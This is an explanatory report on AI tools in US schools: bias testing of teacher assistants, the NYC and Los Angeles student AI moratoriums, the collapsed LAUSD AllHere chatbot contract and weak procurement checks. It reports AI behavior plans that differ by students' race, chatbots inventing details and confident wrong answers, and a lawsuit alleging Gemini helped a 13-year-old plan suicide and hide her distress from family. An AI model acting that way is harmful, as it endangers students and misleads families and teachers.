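MagicSchool, Khanmigo and similar products, often called teacher assistants, turn a teacher's entries on a form into a prompt for a language model. The teacher picks a task, such as a quiz, and enters the grade and topic. These products also write lesson plans, slides, newsletters and easier versions of reading passages. Some draft behavior plans and individualized education programs (IEPs), the legal documents that set out what a school will do for a student with a disability.

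Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, assessed four of these products: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a moderate risk overall, but AI-written IEPs and behavior plans a high risk.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the testers found some lesson plans that repeated misinformation, relied on stereotypes or sanitized controversial parts of history. Privacy International, a campaign group that summarized the findings, cites plans that did not correct the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that MagicSchool produced religious images of Jesus when the testers asked for a picture of a "thug". These examples don't show how often teachers should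 expect such problems.

A lesson plan can also be accurate but ineffective. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programs, told Prothero that text-leveling tools give struggling readers easier passages by default. One easier passage may help, but a student who reads only easier passages all year won't reach grade level. New teachers are the least likely to notice this problem, and they may rely on the tools most.

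The tools also have little information about the class. A plan written from a topic and a grade level can't build on last week's lesson, so a series of such plans may not form a coherent course. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to upload their existing curriculum first and have the software adapt it. Torney similarly advises teachers to decide for themselves how to group students and what each group needs, then have the assistant write the materials.

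Lack of information is a bigger problem in special education. A good individualized education program (IEP) draws on months of test results, classroom observations and conversations, but the assistant has only what the teacher typed. Three of the four products offered to write one anyway, and Torney said the results were misleadingly polished. The polish may lead parents to think that staff know their child well. Common Sense Media advises against using AI to write IEPs, behavior plans, progress reports or 504 plans, which set out accommodations for students with disabilities. Chalkbeat reports that RAND has found teachers already use AI to help develop IEP goals.

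### The behavior-plan test

Common Sense Media tested the behavior-plan tools in Gemini and MagicSchool for bias much as researchers test essay graders, by changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. The prompt described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The testers ran it 50 times with names that people tend to associate with White students and 50 times with names associated with Black students. Half the names in each set were male and half were female.

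Chalkbeat gives three of Gemini's plans. Annie's stressed "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's called for "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement of desired behaviors. Kareem's called only for defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviors.

Chalkbeat describes the plans for Black-sounding names as more punitive, a stronger claim than these excerpts support. Torney thought those plans looked "pretty good" one at a time, and saw the pattern only when he compared the two full sets. Teachers would not make that comparison, because they write a plan for one child and have no reason to run it again under another name.

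Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result, but while it did more testing, Google turned off the Classroom shortcut that offered to generate behavior strategies. MagicSchool said its platform warns about bias and tells users not to enter student names. The company's website called the product "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices".

A small test that fails to reproduce a result like this is weak evidence against it. If a tool really did recommend positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for one group and 60% for the other, a company that reran the test with 50 plans per group would find no statistically significant gap about four times in ten. The statements that Chalkbeat and Prothero quote do not include the number of plans the companies compared. Sample size also limits the original test, because comparing the wording of 100 plans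 will turn up some differences by chance. Common Sense Media could settle much of the dispute by generating several hundred plans per group and counting recommendations it had chosen in advance.

Teachers can leave out students' names without waiting for that, because a name adds nothing useful to a behavior plan. Doing so removes the difference that the test measured, though a description of the student could still bring in other assumptions.

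### Emails, translations and automatic replies

Errors in AI-drafted emails usually come from details the model adds that the teacher didn't provide. If a teacher types "Maya is behind, ask her parents to meet," the draft may say that Maya has missed several assignments, when she has handed in all of them and done poorly. The risk is small if the teacher reads the draft, because the teacher knows Maya and can fix the sentence in seconds.

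Translation is riskier because the sender often can't read the result. For example, a notice might give a family until March 10 to object to a change in their child's placement. If the translation is fluent but says the change takes effect on March 10, the family has no reason to question it and may learn of their right to object only after the deadline. A bilingual colleague could catch the mistake in a minute, but the school has to know which notices need checking.

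Attendance texting software relies on the attendance record, so if a substitute marks the wrong child absent, it will text that child's parents about an absence that never happened. Software that also answers replies can make things worse. If a parent writes back that a child is in the hospital, a person needs to read the message, because the software may respond with another attendance reminder.

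Some districts have offered chatbots that answer questions from students and families, as Los Angeles did with one called Ed. A school secretary who doesn't know whether a summer course counts toward graduation will probably say so and ask a counselor. A language model can write a plausible answer even when the district's documents don't contain one, so it may confidently say yes, and the student might not discover the mistake until senior year. Limiting the chatbot to approved documents and sending all other questions to staff reduces this risk but makes the chatbot less useful.

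### A student in crisis

The most serious failure occurs when a student in distress confides in a chatbot and no adult finds out. A lawsuit that a North Carolina family filed against Google in November 2026 alleges such a failure. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, a 13-year-old girl began using Gemini heavily in December 2025 on her school-issued Chromebook. She came across the chatbot in Google search, through a feature called AI Mode, without looking for one. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers say Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

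According to the complaint, Google's products never sent an alert. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the school's own internet-monitoring software flagged a document the student had written, and that this alert let school staff and her parents step in. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) calls the lawsuit the first known case about AI built into Chromebooks.

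If the account is accurate, a rule against counseling chatbots would not have protected her, because nobody at the school had chosen Gemini for counseling. It would have mattered more whether the search engine on school devices included a chatbot and whether some system alerted an adult. Monitoring software has a drawback, since it scans what students write, and New York City forbids staff to use AI to monitor behavior. A district that applied such a ban strictly might have to give up the kind of software that raised the alarm in this case, if that software uses AI.

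Torney told K-12 Dive that chatbots are not safe for children and teenagers who turn to them for emotional support.

### What New York City staff may do with AI

New York City's March 2026 guidance, whose rules for staff still apply, covers most of these uses. The table follows the list that BK Reader published:

| Use | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson ideas and unit planning | Allowed | Personal data only in tools the district has approved |
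| Drafting messages to families | Allowed | A person reviews and takes responsibility for the message before sending it |
| Translating routine notices | Allowed | A person reviews it, or it carries a notice that AI translated it and says how to get help |
| Translating critical notices | Allowed with review | A qualified linguist edits and approves it |
| Translated or adapted materials for English learners and students with disabilities | Allowed with review | Qualified staff, such as certified bilingual teachers, check it |
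| Finding patterns in student data | Allowed with review | Educators interpret the results |
| Writing IEPs and 504 plans | Forbidden | |
| Counseling and crisis response | Forbidden | |
| Monitoring behavior | Forbidden | |
| Deciding discipline, placement or promotion | Forbidden | |

The translation rules require review of the messages where a mistake would do the most harm. They also depend on someone sorting notices correctly, and a notice about a changed bus stop may seem routine even though a translation error could send a child to the wrong corner. For special education, the city lets AI help make the adapted worksheet that a student's plan calls for but not write the plan. The list does not mention behavior plans for students without IEPs, so a teacher could reasonably read it as allowing the use that Common Sense Media tested.

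### New York City's moratorium on student use

The rules for students changed much more. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban within months. Its March 2026 guidance left most student use to teachers' judgment. Parents objected strongly, and in June the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, put the guidance on hold and said it had "missed the mark", according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

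On September 2, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly, from preschool for two-year-olds through 8th grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of enrollment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The city also banned companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. Students may still use AI that an IEP or 504 plan requires, and the city allows exceptions for English learners and for career programs such as computer science.

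Klein reports that about 38 education products must turn off their generative AI features for these students or leave the schools. They include the reading tutor Amira and products from HMH, the publisher behind the grading tool Writable. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that, days before classes began, the city had not made clear which tools were affected.

High school students get two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them, roughly one in six, can also each join one of five pilots. The time limits range from 15 minutes a week with Quill, a writing tool, to one class period a week on projects with an Intel program. No school may have more than five pilot classes.

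A coalition of parents, students, educators and officials will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. The pilots may give it little useful evidence. A student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week will have spent about seven hours on it by then, which is unlikely to change test scores enough to measure. Schools apply to take part, so their students may differ from those at other schools. The pilots involve only high school students, while the most contested decision is about younger ones. New York City Public Schools says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan", but it chose the tools before finishing the plan.

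### Los Angeles's moratorium

Hours later, at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, Los Angeles administrators announced a stricter rule that barred students from using generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time. The board had not voted on AI. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

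The rule covers about 378,000 students in all grades, and software now blocks generative AI tools on their school laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Previously, students aged 13 or older could use approved AI tools after taking lessons on digital citizenship and reviewing the district's responsible use policy, according to K-12 Dive. The district has no rule for personal devices, though it can track what students do while logged in to a district account.

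Board members Kelly Gonez and Nick Melvoin were surprised but did not object to the pause itself. Melvoin said he felt "some discomfort" that such a big step had not come from the board. Administrators can act faster than a board, and a pause is easy to reverse. But a board vote would have let families who wanted to keep the tools argue for them at a public meeting. The committee is due to recommend a policy by the end of the school year.

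Under the Los Angeles moratorium, students cannot ask a chatbot for comments on a draft in class. Teachers may still use AI on district devices, and the moratorium does not stop them from using a chatbot to grade the final essay.

### The arguments over student use

Parents who support the restrictions argue that schools should not try products on children before anyone has shown that the products are safe and help students learn. One parent told the campaigner Nicki Petrossi that today's children are "the guinea pig generation", according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). After an incident at a Los Angeles school involving AI images from Adobe software, the parent group Schools Beyond Screens told the school board it opposed further use of the product, LAist reports.

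In the Ipsos poll, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to build. These are opinions, and much of the shortcut-taking happens at home, where a ban on school devices has no effect. Still, the poll results support keeping AI out of the hours when a teacher can watch students think for themselves.

Some supporters want the city to go further. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that high school students need the same protection because teenagers use chatbots as therapy. Other critics object to the pilots and to the loose limits on staff.

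Jean-Claude Brizard, who leads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that New York's ban would hurt poor children most, because better-off families will teach their children to use AI at home. Poor students can also use free chatbots on a phone, so the ban would mainly deprive them of a teacher's guidance. That loss is probably small for a ten-year-old, since the tools will have changed by the time the child looks for work. Brizard's argument applies better to Los Angeles, where the moratorium covers seniors who will start jobs or college within a year.

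Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, warned in Axios against discarding tools that help English learners and students with disabilities. As written, New York's exceptions largely address that concern. Julie Samuels, who leads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the high school programs but wanted students to have more than an hour a week. The research is mixed. According to Axios, some studies found that AI tutors improved learning, while others linked AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking.

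Other districts may follow. About half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Good Good Good's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026).

### AI that schools can't easily switch off

Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, doubts that a district can simply turn off generative AI. Lee points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that companies now build it into translation apps, design software and predictive text. Google puts AI summaries at the top of search results by default. Common Sense Media rated the summaries and AI Mode "unacceptable" for children, citing inaccurate answers and missed signs of danger. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, but students can still read them when they appear.

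Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group that wants schools to be cautious about AI, calls this a lazy argument for doing nothing. She says restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. New York's rule creates that pressure, since a vendor that won't turn off its AI loses the country's largest school district as a customer.

*How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported in November that Google would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement. If the district refuses to opt in, it will have to find its students another search engine and check that one for AI as well.

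## The Los Angeles contract with AllHere

The Los Angeles school district launched Ed, an AI chatbot for students, two and a half years before it barred them from using generative AI on district devices. AllHere, the small Boston company that built Ed, collapsed about three months after the launch. Federal prosecutors have since charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who championed the chatbot, resigned in June 2026, four months after the FBI searched his home. He denies wrongdoing, and no charges against him had become public by early December 2026.

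The case is a well-documented example of a large district buying an AI product, and of how little the district's checks on the purchase found. It is not evidence about the accuracy of AI grading, because Ed answered questions about grades and upcoming tests but did not score student work.

### Attendance texts in Miami-Dade

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former middle school math teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. The company sold software that texted students and families about absences. According to WLRN's *South Florida ties to AllHere and ex-Miami schools chief revealed* (2026), the school district in Broward County, Florida, paid AllHere $48,000 for a seven-month contract in 2021 and 2022.

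Neighboring Miami-Dade wanted a larger project. Families were leaving for charter and private schools, and 29% of students would miss at least 18 days in 2022–23. The district wanted software that would let parents write in their own language and teachers read the messages in English. AllHere bid in January 2022. Carvalho, then Miami-Dade's superintendent, left for Los Angeles a month later. He has said he had nothing to do with the award. In October 2022, under his successor, the board voted 7–2 to give AllHere a three-year contract worth $1.89 million.

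Lubby Navarro, one of the two who voted no, asked which districts similar to Miami-Dade had used the company. The chief financial officer named Broward, Los Angeles and New York City. But Broward's contract was very small, and the Los Angeles board had not yet approved one.

Miami-Dade officials say AllHere never produced a working product for their district. Los Angeles voted on its own contract eight months after Miami-Dade did, so it might have learned of problems by calling Miami-Dade first. But Miami-Dade might have said only that the project was running late, which would not have seemed alarming in the first year of a three-year contract.

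### How Los Angeles came to buy Ed

Debra Kerr, a saleswoman who connects education technology companies with schools, had been friends with Carvalho since the 2000s, when she lobbied for the textbook company Pearson. In 2022 AllHere hired her as part-time "Chief Growth Officer" at $180,000 a year, WLRN reports. Her son Richard, an AllHere account manager, later said he had pitched the company to Los Angeles school leaders.

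A former employee of the district's central office shared calendar entries with the news site The 74. Keierleber and Moore (2026) report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that one entry set aside an hour for Carvalho and Kerr in October 2022. Another was an invitation from Kerr to an "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on January 18, 2023, with Smith-Griffin on the list. The invitation does not prove that the meeting took place. The district staff named in the article worked in communications, marketing, partnerships and fundraising, and none worked in technology or teaching.

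Even if it did, it may not have broken any rule. LAUSD's *Cone of Silence* policy forbids bidders and their representatives from contacting officials about a contract from the day the district announces a solicitation until it publishes the recommended winner. The policy applied that January only if the solicitation had already opened. Contact before a solicitation opens can be more useful to a vendor, because the district is still deciding what to ask for. Education Week (2023) reported that as early as December, about a month before the invitation, Carvalho had introduced the idea of an "Individual Acceleration Plan" for every student, which Ed was to help deliver.

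In June 2023, the board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million. Carvalho has said that he had no role in choosing AllHere and that it won through legally required bidding. Published accounts disagree about the contract's length and whether the district sought bids. The rival proposals and the district's evaluation of them would settle the question of bidding, but The 74 requested them in September 2024 and still did not have them in March 2026.

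LAUSD's *Regular Meeting Order of Business* (2023), the agenda for June 6 that year, shows how large contracts reached a vote. Staff asked the board to approve new contracts above $250,000 as part of one item, with the contracts listed in an attachment. The board could pass that item along with others in a single vote unless a member pulled it out for discussion, so a contract with an unfamiliar AI company could pass without any questions.

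### The launch and the collapse

Carvalho launched Ed on March 20, 2024, with the governor and the mayor attending. He said 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately and the rest of the district would follow by fall. Ed was supposed to talk with families in 100 languages, help with attendance and act as a personal assistant to each student. The next month, Carvalho told a conference that it would turn a system of 540,000 students into 540,000 "schools of one".

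Many Los Angeles parents don't speak English, and those who can't read the school's website could have gained a lot from a tool that answered questions about their child's grades. But answering any question from any family is much harder than sending attendance reminders, and Keierleber and Moore describe AllHere as having little or no experience with AI.

In the month of the launch, AllHere also hired a Miami communications firm run by Daisy Gonzalez-Diego, who had been Carvalho's spokesperson in Miami for seven years. WLRN found that her contract called for her to advise both AllHere's managers and the Los Angeles district's senior leaders. The firm later told the bankruptcy court that AllHere still owed it $30,500.

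About three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed nearly all its staff and Smith-Griffin left. The district "unplugged" Ed, and by September 2024 the company was in bankruptcy. In November, Miami-Dade barred AllHere from its contracts for three years.

Two weeks later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). They allege that she took nearly $10 million from investors by lying about AllHere's revenue, then spent some of it on a house and her wedding. She pleaded not guilty. Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin* page shows that in April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case. The court postponed conferences three times that year for such talks, and the file showed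 no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026. No plea deal or trial had become public by early December 2026.

The alleged victims are investors, not school districts. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere fooled people whose job is to examine companies, so a district purchasing office might not have caught false revenue figures either. The office could still have asked to see a chatbot that AllHere had already built for another district.

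### The FBI searches and the resignation

On February 25, 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home, his office and Kerr's house in Florida. Two days later, the board voted unanimously to put him on paid leave (ABC7, *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation*). Federal officials have not said what they are investigating. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation at least partly concerns Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor that brought the chatbot venture to the district (Education Week, 2026).

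The board sent Carvalho a letter on June 8 alleging over a dozen breaches of district rules, some of which it said also broke state law. LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) reports the board's allegations that he had accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and that he had attended dinner events while the district was choosing a contractor.

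If both claims are true, the dinners matter more than the money, because a bidder who discussed the contract with Carvalho over dinner during the solicitation would have broken the cone of silence. It is unclear from LAist's description of the letter who attended the dinners or what they discussed.

Reports also differ on the trip. Before the letter became public, EdSource (2026) cited a Los Angeles Times report, based on unnamed sources, that AllHere had paid for Carvalho to visit the White House in 2023. LAist's summary of the letter links AllHere to a conference and attributes Washington travel to Hazel Health, another district vendor, which provides mental health care by video. The accounts may concern different trips.

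Carvalho's lawyers called the letter a "political hit job" and said that the travel was public and that he had often discussed it with the district's general counsel. They also noted that the board had unanimously renewed his contract in September 2025, more than a year after AllHere failed. The renewal is a good argument that the board did not hold the chatbot's failure against him at the time, but it is a weaker answer to the allegations about gifts, because the board may not have known about them.

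Carvalho resigned effective June 21, days before the board planned to vote on firing him. Three days later, the board unanimously chose Andres Chait, the acting superintendent, to replace him (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Taps Interim Chief as Superintendent 3 Days After Carvalho’s Resignation*).

### Buying, delivery and data

Discussions of AllHere often run together problems that had separate causes and would have needed separate safeguards.

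The problem with the purchase was that Los Angeles chose a small company with almost no record in AI, represented by Kerr, who was a friend of the superintendent and stood to earn a large commission. Kerr claimed $630,000 in the bankruptcy, about 10% of the contract's maximum value, and the company disputed it. WLRN, also citing court filings, puts her claim at $1.3 million, or about 21%. She says AllHere never paid her. The people who evaluated the bids needed to know about the commission and the friendship, even though commissions are normal in sales and having a friend in the business is not misconduct. The 74 asked for any conflict-of-interest forms that AllHere, its representatives or district staff had filed, but got no answer.

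The district paid AllHere about $3 million, or roughly $55 for each of the 55,000 students who were supposed to get Ed immediately. In July 2024 the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding any student, teacher or other employee who had used any part of the system since the launch. Officials later described a smaller pilot in "a small number of schools", each with a sample of students and parents. If 1,000 people tried Ed, the district paid about $3,000 per person.

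School officials have said that the contract's failure did not harm the district financially and that the district received the services and products it paid for. That may be true in a narrow sense, since the district paid less than half of the maximum and a contractor can deliver all the software a contract lists even if nobody uses it. If so, the district agreed to pay for software to be built under terms that tied too little of the price to whether it worked for students. Nobody outside the district can judge the officials' claim without the invoices and purchase orders, which The 74 also requested in 2024.

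A former AllHere manager told The 74 that the company had not properly protected students' private information in the rush to launch Ed. The allegation is separate from Ed's unpopularity and AllHere's insolvency. It is serious because Ed needed access to student records to tell families about grades. The district has published no findings that confirm or refute it.

### What each check produced

In principle, Los Angeles had many ways to catch a bad contract. The table draws on accounts by Keierleber and Moore and by LAist.

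| Check | What the public has seen from it |
|---|---|
| Bidding | No proposals or evaluations as of March 2026 |
| Board vote, June 2023 | Approval of up to $6.2 million |
| Superintendent's yearly disclosure forms | Two dozen payments and gifts from 2022 to 2024 that the board says he left out |
| Inspector general's investigation, from mid-2024 | No mention of AllHere in the office's 2024 or 2025 reports |
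| Task force, promised in July 2024 | No findings as of March 2026 |
| Records requests, September 2024 | An email 17 months later asking whether The 74 still wanted the documents |
| District's investigation of Carvalho | The June 2026 letter, and a report released that August |

The inspector general, who investigates waste and fraud independently of the superintendent, was best placed to look into AllHere. The office opened 62 cases in 2024 and identified nearly $2.5 million in waste, less than the district had paid AllHere. In 2025 it opened 38 cases and identified no waste. The inspector general, Sue Stengel, stepped down at the end of that year. Her office may have held back to avoid interfering with a federal investigation, but it did not respond to The 74's request for comment.

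The task force was flawed from the start because Carvalho was going to appoint its members himself, and they would be examining his own signature project. He promised outside experts who would report in about three months, but Education Week (2026) noted in March that there had been no public announcement about the group since.

California requires officials to report outside income and gifts every year so that the public can compare them with the officials' decisions, but the forms depend on each official's honesty and memory. The board also listed payments for consulting calls with education technology companies and travel paid for by the publisher Scholastic. Carvalho's lawyers say that he never intentionally concealed anything and that some of the events were well publicized. If so, the district could have checked the forms against its own press releases years earlier.

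Both sides claim support from the district's investigation. The lawyers say it found no evidence that Carvalho violated federal law in dealing with AllHere or any other vendor. The board alleges breaches of district policy and state law in its letter, so both claims could be true. The district declined to answer LAist's further questions about the letters.

The 74 broke the story of AllHere's collapse, and a former employee raised the alarm about data. No district check is known to have raised concerns about AllHere before it failed. Schools Beyond Screens, the Los Angeles parent group, now wants an audit of every education technology contract signed under Carvalho. The June letter gives this demand some support, since it says that Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software, and LEGO's education division also paid for Carvalho's trips. The trips are a reasonable basis for choosing which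 contracts to audit first, though they don't show that any contract was bad.

### The iPad program of 2013

Los Angeles had a similar experience a decade earlier. In 2013, before Carvalho arrived, the district set out to give an iPad to every student, teacher and school administrator, with Apple and Pearson as vendors. EdWeek Market Brief's *L.A. District's Contract With Apple, Pearson Criticized in Report* (2014) put the project's cost at $1 billion. Few classrooms made much use of the devices, and the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts. That investigation ended without charges, and the current one may too, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

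The district reviewed the iPad purchase much more openly. School board member Monica Ratliff led a committee of parents, employee representatives and district officials that heard more than 27 hours of presentations over ten months. Its draft report became public in August 2014. The committee found poor planning, a lack of transparency and a flawed bidding process that needlessly limited the district's choice of products and prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD report faults iPad bidding* (2014).

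The Ratliff committee published its criticism of the iPad program about a year after the program began. More than two years after AllHere collapsed, the public still has no comparable account of how the company won its contract. The district has said it cannot discuss specifics during the federal investigation. Investigators may well want witnesses to keep quiet, but the investigation is a weaker reason to withhold the bids, scores and invoices, which The 74 requested 17 months before the FBI searches.

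## How districts buy AI tools and where the checks fail

Most districts follow the same steps to buy any software. Someone identifies a need or hears a sales pitch, and the district either invites bids or uses an exemption from bidding. Staff review the product's security and privacy, the school board votes on the contract, and schools start using the tool. A year or more later, the district decides whether to renew. Most AI tools cost much less than the Los Angeles chatbot and attract less attention at every step.

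### Pitches and bids

A district that starts with a need can judge products by whether they meet it. Scott Langford, the superintendent in Sumner County, Tennessee, told Sequeira that the district turned to AI because its middle school reading scores had stopped rising. Langford thinks most products on the market do little to change how students learn.

Other purchases start with the seller. Vendors were promoting AI products to New York teachers through their work email, according to *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), a post on NYC Public School Parents, the blog of parent advocate Leonie Haimson. Dacia Toll, co-founder of Coursemojo, the reading tool Sumner County chose, told Sequeira that some districts feel behind if they aren't using AI. A district that buys for that reason can't easily tell later whether the purchase worked, because it never said what the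 tool was for.

For larger purchases, a district usually publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and invites vendors to bid. Staff compare the written proposals, the prices and the vendors' past customers. They rarely see how a product performs with the district's own students, and any accuracy figure in a proposal is based on other students.

### The security and privacy review

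Sequeira reports that in most cases a vendor must sign an agreement on student data, complete a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews. Reviewers learn where student data goes and who can see it, but not whether the product's scores are right. Allentown, Pennsylvania, reviews AI programs in two phases and treats student safety and data security as non-negotiable. Its vendors must agree that the district owns the chat logs and promise not to train AI on student data, but a grading tool could meet those conditions and still score English learners too low.

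New York City's review now requires vendors to disclose what their AI can do. But the review only determines which products schools may use, and the city does not record which schools use them. Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reports that of 528 schools that answered a survey by state auditors, 218 used at least 70 different applications. After hackers broke into the student-records program PowerSchool, city officials had to contact schools individually to find the four affected. If a grading tool turned out to be biased, they would have the same trouble finding which students' grades to check.

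The department disputed the auditors' claim that it lacked central oversight, saying schools must choose from approved products, but agreed to start tracking what each school uses. Haimson, who sat on the city's working group on AI in schools, says an official refused to give the group a list of AI products in use, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes the state comptroller as finding that the city as a whole still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

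### One vote in San Diego

In summer 2023, San Diego Unified bought Writable, the essay-grading tool that Jen Roberts uses, according to CalMatters' *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*. The school board's vote drew no attention until the following June, when Roberts described the tool to CalMatters and the district declined to say what it had paid. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, then found the contract in board documents.

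The district agreed to pay the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt about $83,000 to put the district's high school English curriculum on the company's online platform, run dozens of training sessions over three years and provide Writable. The contract was one of more than 70 items on the superintendent's consent agenda, which the board approves in a single vote. The board passed them all unanimously without discussing the contract.

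Board member Richard Barrera told Voice of San Diego he hadn't known the district had AI grading software, and he wasn't confident he would have voted for it without discussion and community input. Board president Shana Hazan hadn't known either, though she reads every item on every consent agenda. The documents mentioned Writable once and never mentioned AI.

The price, less than $28,000 a year, would not have alerted anyone. When Los Angeles staff asked their board to approve new contracts that same summer, the cutoff was $250,000. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CalMatters that scrutiny should depend on how a district uses a tool, and that grading and dropout prediction deserve a high-risk label. A board could apply her idea by having staff state, for every contract, whether the product scores students or makes predictions about them, and by taking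 contracts for such products off the consent agenda.

A public discussion might have covered how closely teachers would check the software. Roberts said in 2024 that she often spot-checked Writable's feedback but didn't always look at it.

Michael Murad, a district spokesperson, told CalMatters that staff would make "an increased effort" to give the board relevant details about contracts. Staff can do that only if they know the details themselves. Michael Matsuda, who runs the Anaheim high school district and had hosted an AI summit for educators from 30 states, told CalMatters he didn't know whether his own teachers used AI to grade.

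San Francisco school district staff put a one-year contract for ChatGPT Edu, covering 12,000 users, on the school board's agenda for February 10, 2026. The price was blacked out in the board's copy, according to Briefly's *In midst of labor talks, SFUSD proposes deal with OpenAI* (2026). Both sides had already signed the order form, the district on January 22 and OpenAI on January 26, and the contract was due to start on February 2, eight days before the scheduled vote. The district pulled the item before the meeting.

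### Buying without a vote

Some AI tools reach classrooms without going to a board, for example through an update to software the district already owns. Alix Gallagher, the Stanford policy researcher, told CalMatters that San Diego's board is very probably not the only one with AI bundled into a contract, and that staff will need to ask vendors about updates as well as new products.

Sorting this out afterward is hard, as New York found with its moratorium on student use of AI. Chalkbeat obtained the list of affected products after more than a month of requests (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). The list included widely used reading and math curriculums and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed. Several companies said their products did not use the kind of AI the city had banned. A few said they had switched off the AI features and received permission to continue.

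Schools also buy AI tools individually. District staff can usually make purchases below a set price without inviting bids, and one school's subscription to one tool often costs less than that. By December 2024, 46,000 students in 162 New York City schools were using an AI reading tutor from EPS Learning, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024). Chalkbeat's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9 million proposal* (2024) cites city records showing that the education department had spent at least $1.4 million with the company in two years. If all of that money went to the tutor, the city spent about $4,300 a year per school, or $15 per student. The city's comptroller objected only when the department proposed one large contract for the tutor, which many schools already had.

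A district can also buy through a contract that another public agency has already negotiated. This saves months of work and may get a better price, but the board may see only the seller's name. The August 2024 agenda of New York's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy (2024), listed a five-year, $131 million purchase of software and hardware from World Wide Technology through another agency's contract, but the listing did not name any products.

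Districts have the least record of free accounts, because a teacher who signs up for a chatbot accepts the company's standard terms and the district has no contract to review. Instructure counted 3,001 digital tools per district, which gives some idea of how much software a reviewer would face. Instructure sells the Canvas platform, so it benefits if districts decide they have too many separate products. Its count is based on what 12.6 million users launched through Canvas, so it presumably leaves out chatbots that teachers open in a browser.

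Instructure also found that students and educators used only four tools each on average, and Tracy Weeks, its senior director of education policy, told Sequeira that districts had done "a lot of digital hoarding". She is probably partly right, but different people use different tools, so the average doesn't mean the other 2,997 are idle. A reviewer who spent two hours on each tool would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

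### New York's panel votes no

The Panel for Educational Policy has refused AI contracts more publicly than any other board described here. A contract needs 13 votes to pass.

| Date | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | EPS Learning's AI reading tutor, $1.9 million | Officials withdrew it hours before the vote |
| October 2025 | EPS Learning, Lumi and Kiddom | Not approved |
| April 2026 | Age of Learning, for preschool to grade 2 | Rejected |
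| April 2026 | Kaplan's digital learning products, $500,000 | Approved |
| August 2026 | Oracle extension, $1.65 million | Failed, with 9 for and 6 against |
| September 2026 | Oracle extension, $1.65 million | Approved, with 16 for and 4 against |

Haimson (2025), in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*, credits the panel's October 2025 vote against the contracts to parents, a teacher and a student who spoke against them. *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products* (Haimson, 2025) reports that the panel had already voted down three of the four AI vendors on its December agenda in October.

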